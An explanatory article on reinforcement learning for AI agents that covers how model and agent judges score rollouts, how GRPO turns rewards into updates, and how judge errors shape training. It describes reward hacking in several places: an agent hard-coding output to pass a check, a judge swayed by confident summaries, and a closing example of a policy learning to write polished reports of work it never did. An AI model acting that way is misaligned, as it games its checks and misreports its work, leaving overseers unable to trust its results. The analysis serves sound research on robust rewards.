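# Agents that judge and direct other agents during reinforcement learning

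## How agents are trained, and where other agents enter

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score from a person, a program or another model. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now use this method to turn language models into agents, which work through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands, searching the web or clicking through applications.

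Other agents can enter this training in two places. A second agent can inspect the model's attempt and score it. The model can also learn to split a task during its attempt and hand the pieces to other agents that work at the same time. Both practices have advocates and critics, and much of their argument depends on how a score changes the model.

### Policy, rollout and reward

Suppose a coding agent must write a small command-line program that reads a file of household expenses and prints the total for each category. The working folder holds one sample file. The agent can list the folder, read and write files, and run commands.

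The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, writes it as π(a | H), the probability of action a given the history H of everything the agent has done and observed so far. The rule has to depend on the history because the agent never sees the whole state of the computer, only what its actions reveal.

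A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, including every command the agent issues and everything it observes. The policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so two rollouts of the same task can end very differently.

The *reward* is a number that scores the rollout. Usually it is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, and it arrives only at the end. Hu and colleagues say a typical rollout in their field is 50 to 200 steps long, so the agent gets one number as feedback on all of those steps. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for the success or failure, and it gets harder when several agents share one result.

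### From rewards to updates

A raw reward is hard to learn from because it doesn't show how the result compares with what was expected. A pass gives no new information if the policy always passes the task, but a lot if it nearly always fails. Older methods train a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. This model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it has no value model. Instead, the policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expected reward.

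For each attempt the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the expenses program. Attempt A works. Attempt B prints the right totals for the sample file only because the agent typed them into the code, so the output is wrong for any other file. Attempt C crashes on a blank line. In attempt D, the agent runs out of steps before it finishes.

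The true rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. A lies 0.75 above the mean and the others 0.25 below it. The squared distances average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing gives A an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. (This divides the sum of squares by the group size, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

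The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens (words and word fragments) that the policy wrote in A more probable and those it wrote in B, C and D less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Two mechanisms keep the change small. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. With a single reward at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the agent opened attempt A with ten useless commands, training reinforces those too.

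Now let a judge score the same group and wrongly pass B.

| Attempt | Result | True reward | Advantage | Judge's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Totals typed into the code | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Crashes on a blank line | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Unfinished | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

B has gone from −0.58 to +1. Training now reinforces typed-in totals and the working program equally, and it reinforces the working program less than it should.

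The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the judge wrongly fails A, all four rewards are 0, so no attempt differs from the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, notes that groups with equal rewards are common even when the checker is right.

False passes affect training most on hard tasks. If all four attempts at a task fail, correct rewards produce no update. If a judge wrongly passes one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73. In a group of 16, a single false pass would get +3.87, because its reward is more standard deviations above the group mean.

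Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a task with success rate p, the division weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is 2 for a task the policy passes half the time and about 10 for one it passes one time in a hundred. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removed the division, along with a correction for length, in a variant named Dr. GRPO. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also uses plain differences from the mean, according to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). Without the division, the advantages under the faulty judge in the example become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so B still gains.

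The damage a judge's errors do over a whole training run depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to provoke them. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors shrink the average gap in reward between a success and a failure from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A judge that wrongly passes a tenth of failures and wrongly rejects a tenth of successes leaves a gap of 0.8, which mostly just slows the policy's learning. The policy learns nothing if the gap is zero and learns to fail if it is negative.

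A systematic error depends on some feature of the attempt. Suppose the judge passed B because the agent ended with a confident summary. Other attempts with confident summaries will then tend to pass too, GRPO will make such summaries more common, and the judge will be wrong more often as training goes on. Gupta and Joshi found that such errors can stall or wreck training, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

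### Where the reward comes from

A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed rule or program. For the expenses task, it might be a test suite that runs the program on several files and checks the totals. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its R1-Zero model on such rewards: a match with the known answer in mathematics, predefined test cases in code, and a smaller check on response format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But a rule covers only what its author thought to check. If the test suite contains only the sample file, attempt B passes. A checker that compares strings may also reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

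A *learned reward model* is a network that scores responses, usually after training on pairs in which one response is labeled better. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training, Verma (2026) writes that a model picks up taste from a learned judge and judgment from a program. DeepSeek-AI used both learned reward models and programs. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, but did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Even on general tasks, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

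A *model judge* is a language model that reads the attempt and scores it without using tools, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A judge that writes out an evaluation, from which the reward is derived, is a *generative reward model*. The Kimi Team uses rule-based rewards where a task has a checkable solution, and adds generative reward models for qualities that rules capture poorly, such as the right level of detail or the look of a finished document. It varies the rubrics to make hacking harder. A large training run may therefore combine several sources of reward.

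An *agent judge* takes actions to check an attempt before scoring it. It could check attempt B by writing a new expenses file, running the program on it, and seeing that the totals don't change. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) defines such a judge as an agent with abilities similar to those of the agents it evaluates. The idea goes back at least to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it as a source of reward signals.

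During training, an agent judge supplies a reward just as a test suite does. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that operate desktop software, where a screenshot may not show what a saved file contains. After each rollout, the judge decides which facts need checking, and a separate model gathers the evidence in the live application. The reward is 1 if the judge finds that the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise, and standard GRPO uses these rewards to update the agent. The judge is *frozen* at this stage, so training uses it but does not update it.

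An agent judge provides more evidence but uses more computing. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Running a test suite that many times is routine, but having an agent investigate each attempt takes a lot of computing, so Wang and colleagues trained their judge to stop looking once it had enough evidence.

### Agents inside the attempt

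Judges change only the reward, but other agents can also become part of the attempt itself. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task, creates other agents for the parts, and combines their results. Each agent it creates is a *sub-agent*, which works on its part in its own context, meaning it sees its instructions and its own observations but not necessarily the rest of the job.

The expenses program is too small to need this. If the job grew to cover statements from twenty banks, each in a different format, an orchestrator could assign each format to its own sub-agent, run all twenty at once, and combine their code into one program. Creating a sub-agent is then another action the policy can choose, and reinforcement learning can make it more or less likely, as it can with any other action.

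*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. None of the methods in the survey, which covers work up to early May 2026, explicitly trained the decision of when to stop.

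The single reward at the end now applies to all the agents. Suppose nineteen of the twenty readers work, one misreads dates, and the finished program fails its tests. If every agent's tokens receive the same negative advantage, training discourages the good work on the other nineteen. The orchestrator's plan may have been sound, or its vague instructions may have caused the failure, but the reward is the same either way. One response is to freeze the sub-agents and update only the orchestrator, as Moonshot AI does in its Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Another is to train every agent and divide the credit better.

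### How AI feedback began

People used one model's judgments to train another before today's agents existed. According to Zhang, language model training moved from human preferences to preferences from AI judges, then to verifiable rewards, long reasoning, and finally agents that use tools over many turns.

The second step was *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a December 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. It aimed to train a harmless assistant using about ten written principles instead of human labels for harm. The assistant first criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles, and trained on the revisions. It then produced pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness. During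 reinforcement learning, the preference model scored the assistant's attempts to supply the reward, and the model that applied the principles scored none of them. Bai and colleagues named the method "RL from AI Feedback". They also warned that handing supervision to AI would automate decisions further and might obscure them.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model as judge and trainee. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them on a five-point scale. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and the next version of the model trained on these pairs through direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test of instruction-following rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged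 by GPT-4. The model also got better at judging, but not at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in practice.

Both papers are now dated, since they dealt with single written answers from models far weaker than current ones, and neither judge could run anything. Self-reward survives in simpler forms. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one with no rubric, in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The 2022 and 2024 papers left open how far a model can improve by training on the verdicts of a judge much like itself, a question that is more pressing for agents.

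### Positions and disputed points

Researchers disagree about where reward should come from. Some favour judges that investigate, because many tasks have no test suite and a judge that only reads can miss things that investigation would reveal. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which covers 155 tasks in search, data systems and graphical interfaces, agent judges consistently outperformed model judges. Others favour rules wherever possible, because a program takes little compute, applies the same standard to every attempt, and doesn't reward a wrong answer for being persuasive. Researchers also disagree about which agents in a team to train. Some train an orchestrator over frozen sub-agents to keep training stable and credit clear. Others train the whole team, since a frozen sub-agent cannot learn from its mistakes or adapt to the orchestrator's instructions.

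The choice depends partly on whether judges show *self-preference*, meaning that they score outputs from themselves or their model family above the outputs' real quality. This would matter a good deal when the judge and the policy descend from the same model. The choice also depends on whether policies learn to fool their judges during training, and how often.

The third question is whether judge rewards produce better agents. Agreement with human labels does not settle this, because a judge can agree with people on a fixed set of attempts and still give misleading rewards as the policy changes during training. The direct test is to train the same agent twice, changing only the reward. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *SeekJudge*, was the first to make such a comparison for computer-use agents between a model-based reward and a benchmark's own rules.

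The last question is whether learned parallel work beats a single agent, and if so, whether in quality or only in speed. Running more agents at once does not prove either. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

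## The case for judges that investigate before they score

Advocates of investigating judges begin with tasks that no program can check. A script can compare an expenses total with the right answer, but it can't tell whether a research summary covers the important findings or whether a chart is readable. Even when a program could check a task, someone has to write that program. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for checking computer-use agents need separate logic for each task, break easily and are hard to produce in bulk.

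Advocates also object to scoring only the final result. Zhuge and colleagues compare this to testing a student with multiple-choice questions. Under such scoring, an agent that loads the data correctly, trains a sensible model and then saves its report under the wrong filename gets the same score of 0 as an agent that did nothing.

Both points support model judges of any kind, including those that only read. The argument for a judge that acts is that it can look for evidence missing from the transcript. A transcript holds only what the agent looked at, which may not include what decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task to disable Presenter Console, an option in presentation software. The setting is in a menu that the recorded screenshots don't show, so a judge that only reads has to guess. Applications in different states can also produce identical screenshots.

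### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

Zhuge and colleagues tested the idea on software development in 2024 and published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They first built DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI-development tasks. One task is to follow a blog post and write a script that hides text inside images. The images must have 1080p resolution, and some must contain the word "FUTURE".

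Each task has a list of requirements, and there are 365 requirements and 125 optional preferences across all tasks. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. In the image task, the resolution requirement depends on the script, and the "FUTURE" images depend on the resolution requirement. Zhuge and colleagues therefore score requirements both independently and by counting a requirement only if the ones it depends on are also met.

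Three open-source systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted the tasks. All three ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best at the time, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Three human experts then judged every requirement. They spent about 58 hours judging separately and 28.5 hours discussing their differences until they agreed. Before the discussion, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements.

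When dependencies between requirements were counted, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each met about 29% of the requirements, and MetaGPT met under 7%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed only one of the 55 tasks in full. A pass-or-fail reward would have been 0 on the other 54, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all score 0. Scoring each requirement would still separate better attempts from worse ones, which makes intermediate scores attractive for training.

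The agent judge checks one requirement at a time. A graph module maps the project's files and the dependencies between them, and a locate module finds the files that the requirement concerns. A read module opens them and supports 33 formats, including images and video. If there is a log of the developer agent's actions, a retrieve module pulls out the relevant passages. An ask module then decides whether the evidence satisfies the requirement.

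Zhuge and colleagues designed three more modules but dropped them. The planning module, which chose the judge's next actions, was unstable. The memory module stored earlier verdicts, so one mistake could cause a chain of others. The code search module added little because the projects had only hundreds of lines of code. Today's agents write much larger projects, where search may matter more. This judge investigates by opening files, since none of the eight modules runs the developer's program.

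Most of the gain came from opening the right files. On OpenHands, the judge's verdicts matched the human consensus on 65.0% of requirements with only the ask module. Agreement rose to 76.0% with the graph added, then to 82.2% with file reading and 90.4% with the module that locates relevant files. The retrieve module did not help on OpenHands, though Zhuge and colleagues found it useful for the other two systems.

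The table compares the judges when they had the finished project but no hand-collected log of how the agent built it. The last column shows the score a judge would get by rejecting every requirement, calculated from the share of requirements that the human experts accepted.

| System judged | Model judge | Agent judge | Average single expert | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 77.9% |
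| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 55.2% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% | 57.1% |

On OpenHands, the model judge did little better than a judge that rejects everything. It accepted 11.5% of the requirements, while the experts accepted 42.9%. Its 84.2% agreement with the experts on MetaGPT is high mainly because MetaGPT failed most requirements. When given the logs, the model judge agreed with the experts 69% to 72% of the time, and the agent judge 87% to 92%.

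The agent judge agreed with the experts' consensus about as often as a single expert did. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because they produced the consensus themselves. A majority vote of the three experts did better than either, at 94% to 95%.

A judge that often agrees with experts on single requirements can still make errors that would matter in training. The agent judge was too lenient with GPT-Pilot, marking 53.0% of requirements as met, while the experts marked 44.8%. It counted three whole tasks as solved, while the experts counted one. If a training run had rewarded only fully solved tasks, at least two of those three rewards would have gone to failed attempts.

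The agent judge took about two hours and cost $30.58, while the human experts took 86.5 hours, which would cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. The model judge finished in 11 minutes but cost almost as much as the agent judge, $29.63, because it had no step to select the relevant files. The agent judge cost about 19 cents for each of the 165 attempts. At that price, judging the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have cost about $1 million.

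Zhuge and colleagues did not train a policy on the judge's verdicts, though they suggested that judges and agents might improve each other in a cycle. Their experiment supports the claim that a judge gives better verdicts when it opens files, but it doesn't show whether the judge would stay accurate if a policy learned to exploit its mistakes.

### Judges in Moonshot's training

Moonshot AI has used model judges to train several generations of its Kimi models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a system that combines automatic checks with a model judge. Mathematics problems have known answers, and software tasks have tests that run in sandboxes, which are isolated computers for executing an agent's code. Moonshot could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check, so the model judges its own outputs on those tasks.

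K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them using rubrics. Some rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some aim to block reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own judgment of quality unless Moonshot has made that rubric mandatory. Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot fine-tuned the critic on human and other preference data to give it some initial skill.

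Moonshot also keeps training the critic while the policy learns, using the policy's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. On these tasks a program supplies the correct verdict, so the critic gets a reliable signal about its own mistakes. The updates also expose the critic to the policy's current behaviour, whereas a frozen critic would have to judge responses that looked less and less like the ones it had learned from.

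The method depends on judgment carrying over from one kind of task to another. A critic that gets better at spotting a wrong calculation may also get better at noticing that an essay contradicts itself, but it is less obvious why it would get better at telling a moving story from a dull one. *Kimi K2* credits the method with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but the training recipe had many parts, so these improvements don't show how much the refined critic contributed. The critic and the policy are also the same model, so the critic may favor its own outputs.

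For some tasks, *Kimi K2* combines rules and judges. Code checks whether a response meets requirements such as a length limit, and a model judges whether it followed instructions that take some interpretation. Another check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to find factual claims that aren't supported by the material the agent has seen, and used its verdicts as a reward.

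For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot extended its generative reward models, which judge work using varied rubrics, from conversation to agents that write code, search, or produce documents and other finished work. The models' scores supplement the verified rewards, so two coding attempts that both pass their tests can receive different rewards if one follows the user's instructions more closely.

This layering partly addresses the objection that judges are unreliable. If a program checks whether the code works, a judge's mistake about style can't make a failed attempt count as a working one, although it can still change which working attempts the policy imitates. Layering doesn't help with tasks where no program can check the result, which are the ones advocates of judges care about most.

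Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may go further. An independent reimplementation, *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026), lists "an agentic generative reward model" as part of K3's post-training. The name suggests a judge that acts before it scores, but the listing doesn't describe what the judge can do. The abstract of Moonshot's own report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with sandboxes that keep their state during very long attempts, but doesn't mention the reward model. The evidence that Moonshot now trains with an agent judge is therefore second-hand and includes no measurement of the judge's effect.

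### Training a judge to run code

A judge with tools won't necessarily use them well. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by letting judges write and run Python code. Their system, TIR-Judge, scores a single response, compares two, or picks the best of several.

An example from the TIR-Judge paper shows why code helps. A user asked for a letter in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge wrote a short program, which counted 58 in response A and 60 in response B. The program also found that B was not entirely in capitals, so the judge chose A. Qwen3-8B, the base model for one version of TIR-Judge, tried to count by reading and got 23 and 20. It concluded that both responses failed, then preferred B, partly because B supposedly had more Os.

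But Qwen3-8B did not improve when Xu and colleagues gave it code execution without further training. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark with known correct verdicts, its accuracy went from 65.5% to 65.7% at comparing two responses and fell from 61.1% to 56.7% at scoring single responses. On IFBench, which tests judgments about following instructions, its accuracy on single responses fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google, gained about three points on PPE's paired comparisons with code execution and no training as a judge. The loss in accuracy from untrained tool use may therefore shrink as models get better at using tools.

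Xu and colleagues trained their judges on about 26,000 examples in which one response was known to be better, either from human preferences or from an automatic check. Their reward combines three conditions:

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

Here "correct" is 1 if the judge prefers the right response and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 only if the output follows the required format and any code runs without errors in at most three calls. A judgment earns 1 if it is correct and clean, and 0.1 if it is correct but not clean. A wrong judgment earns 0 even if it is clean, so the judge can't earn reward just by running programs.

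The format condition also requires the judge to use no tools on safety and general helpfulness prompts. This discourages pointless code, but it means that the designers, rather than the judge, decided that code was unnecessary for those prompts.

After training, one 8-billion-parameter version of the judge reached 75.7% on PPE's paired comparisons and 70.3% on single responses. It learned without examples from a stronger model, yet did about as well as a version that first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instead, Xu and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the judge's own successful attempts, keeping the shortest or the ones with the fewest tool calls.

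Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison isolates the effect of tools better than comparing different models does, and it suggests the value of tools depends on the task. A program can count letters or check a calculation, but it is little help in judging whether a reply is considerate.

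TIR-Judge has not been used as a training reward, which Xu and colleagues left to future work. They tested it by best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several answers and the judge picks one. On competition mathematics and a difficult coding benchmark, its choices were 3.9 to 6.7 points more accurate than those of RRM, a judge that only reasons in text. Selection is an easier setting than training because the policy does not adapt to the judge.

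### Learning what to check and when to stop

TIR-Judge runs its code on written responses, but VeriCUA, the judge from Wang and colleagues, has to work in the application that the policy has just used. A separate model, called the probe, clicks through the application to gather evidence for the judge, and it stays frozen while the judge trains.

The judge receives the task, the list of the policy's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if every check is satisfied and failure if any check is violated. Otherwise, the judge passes the unresolved checks to the probe, which has up to 15 steps to find evidence. The judge then updates its checks and can send the probe out a second time. The probe is instructed not to edit or save anything, so that it doesn't complete the task for the policy.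 The judge is instructed not to accept a label such as "Done" in the action history as evidence.

A well-chosen check can save the probe many steps. One task was to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues used as an untrained judge, proposed a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. VeriCUA's check was to look for a single slide without notes, which would prove failure. In the Presenter Console task, VeriCUA's check named the menu that holds the setting, and the probe got there in two steps. When a check didn't give the location, the probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting.

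GRPO compares a group of runs that start from the same state. The policy can produce such a group by restarting the task many times, but such a judge starts from the state in which one attempt ended. Probing changes that state, and running the attempt again may not reproduce it. Wang and colleagues therefore allow one investigation per attempt and use REINFORCE++ to compare its reward with those from other attempts in the batch.

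With no second investigation for comparison, the judge has to learn from the reward itself when probing is worthwhile. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 without the probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict receives −0.7 without the probe and −0.3 with it. The reward is −1 if the judge fails to reach a verdict.

These numbers set a threshold. Let p be the chance that an immediate verdict is right, and q the chance that a verdict after probing is right. If both routes end in a verdict, the average rewards are:

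answer now = p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

probe first = 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

If the judge is 60% likely to be right from the screenshots, probing increases its expected reward only if it raises that probability above 62%. At 80%, probing has to raise it above 96%. Above about 82%, probing doesn't increase the expected reward even if it would remove all doubt. The judge therefore learns to accept some avoidable errors to save computing.

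Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on about 1,270 successful investigations by Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 280 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. OSWorld's own checking programs supplied the correct verdicts. On a separate set of attempts, the 4-billion-parameter version of the judge agreed with those programs 73.7% of the time before training, 79.4% after fine-tuning and 82.0% after reinforcement learning.

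The test also covered MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, and WebArena-Verified, a set of web tasks, neither of which the judge had trained on. It used attempts by five agents, 414 from OSWorld and 100 from each of the other two sets. ZeroGUI, in the table below, is a judge that reads only the recorded screenshots.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
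| ZeroGUI | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with two examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, untrained as a judge | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| VeriCUA 4B before training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| VeriCUA 4B after training | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| VeriCUA 1B after training | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Even the 1-billion-parameter judge had a higher average than GPT-5.4, after starting at 50.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that knowing how to investigate matters more than model size. Their results support this for the models they tested, but VeriCUA's lead in accuracy over GPT-5.4 varies a lot. It is about 11 points on phones, 4 on the web and almost zero on OSWorld, where VeriCUA trained. Its main benefit on OSWorld is that its probe used 56.9% fewer tokens. Agreement of 63% on web tasks is also low for a training reward, since random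 guessing would agree half the time.

The set of attempts may have made all the judges look better than they are. Wang and colleagues kept an attempt only if repeating its actions six times gave the same outcome each time. This makes the comparison between judges fair, but it leaves out the unpredictable cases that a judge would encounter in training.

Access to the live application improved verdicts. The trained 4B judge agreed with OSWorld's programs on 74.1% of attempts without probing and 82.0% with up to two rounds of probing. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a judge that can't investigate may have to answer "uncertain", which counts as wrong. Agreement hardly changed with the size of the probe model, staying between 82.0% and 82.7% for three models ranging from 4 billion to 35 billion parameters.

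Wang and colleagues then used the judge to provide the reward. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks, changing only the source of the reward. They tested the policies on those tasks and on 74 others that involve several applications. A task counts as solved if the policy succeeds at least once in four tries. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

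| Source of reward | Training tasks solved (of 206) | New tasks solved (of 74) | Total (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| VeriCUA before judge training | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| VeriCUA after judge training | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The trained judge produced the best policy on both sets, raising the overall success rate from 43.9% to 47.1%. This is direct evidence that an agent judge can supply a useful reward. But the differences are small. The policy trained with VeriCUA solved five more tasks than the one trained with ZeroGUI, which could plausibly be due to chance.

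It is also unclear how much of the gain came from investigation. While the policy was training, the judge called the probe for only 4.3% of its verdicts and based the rest on the action history and screenshots. Training had made the judge better at reading this evidence as well as at probing, which may explain much of the gain.

The judge stayed fairly accurate as the policy changed. During the policy's training, it agreed with OSWorld's programs on 81.4% of attempts, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge. Its lead narrowed from 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second. It also rejected fewer successful attempts, with a false-negative rate of 4.6% instead of 10.0%. Since it was wrong on 18.6% of attempts overall, most of its errors were probably false passes, which reward the policy for failed attempts.

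OSWorld's programs could have scored all 206 training tasks, but Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on those scores for comparison. Their experiment therefore ranks VeriCUA above other judges but does not show whether it matches the rules it learned from. VeriCUA also needed those rules to learn, just as Kimi K2's critic needed verifiable tasks, so the case for using such judges on tasks with no checking program depends on how well their skill transfers. The most direct evidence of that so far is VeriCUA's scores on phone and web tasks.

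## The case for rewards checked by rule

VeriCUA and Kimi K2's critic both learned to judge from tasks that a program had scored. The rival view is that developers should train the policy on a program's score wherever one is available, and try to make a task checkable before turning to a judge.

Besides the low cost and consistency of programs, Verma points out that developers know exactly what computation they are rewarding, so when training goes wrong they can work out why. Verma also warns that a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward model.

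### What DeepSeek chose, and what it does now

Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularising verifiable rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI explained that it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks partly because it had seen reward hacking, and partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the whole process. It acknowledged that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, so there it relied largely on human-annotated examples. It called going further on such tasks an open challenge.

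The company has since changed half of this approach. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still favours simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model that uses rubrics. The model being trained serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek-AI says this gives "highly robust scoring" with few human annotations.

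Moonshot similarly mixes rules with self-judgment. In practice, both developers agree on using rules where rules work, but which tasks should be judged by rules and which by models remains open. Even mathematics does not rely entirely on rules. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model, as the product of work that included training a verifier model and adding a check on the verifier's own evaluations.

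### What a judge's errors do to the reward

Let p be the policy's success rate, a the chance that the judge passes a success, and b the chance that it passes a failure. Then:

expected reward = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

If the judge's average rewards for successful attempts (a) and failed attempts (b) stay the same whatever the policy does, the policy can raise its expected reward only by changing its success rate (p). As long as a is larger than b, a higher success rate earns a higher expected reward. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, raising p from 40% to 50% raises the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.50. A perfect judge, with a = 1 and b = 0, would have added 0.10 instead of 0.08.

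The slope a − b is the gap in average reward between a success and a failure, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out its effect under GRPO. The average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. In their model, the success rate then changes at a speed proportional to:

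(J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

As long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast the policy learns. Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training a small Qwen model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Slower learning still matters because training has to stop at some point. In that experiment at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The formula also implies that noise hurts most on hard tasks. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the advantage gap at a 40% success rate falls from 2.04 to 1.62. At a 1% success rate, it falls from about 10 to 2.6, because eleven out of every twelve attempts that pass are failures.

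Other experiments mostly support the hopeful reading, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also takes. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and 75.9% with no flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

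### When errors depend on what the policy does

The derivation fails if the policy can change b. Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time, and the policy can instead write a polished report of work it never did. The report never succeeds, but the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.42 and the fake report earns 0.60, so training favours the fake report.

An audit before training could easily miss this. If only 1% of attempts are fake reports, the judge wrongly passes 10.8% of all failures, barely more than the 10% it passes among failed honest attempts. Once the policy produces only fake reports, the judge wrongly passes 60% of them. Honest work would earn more reward than faking only if it succeeded more than 62.5% of the time, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the policy gets good at the task before it learns to fake reports.

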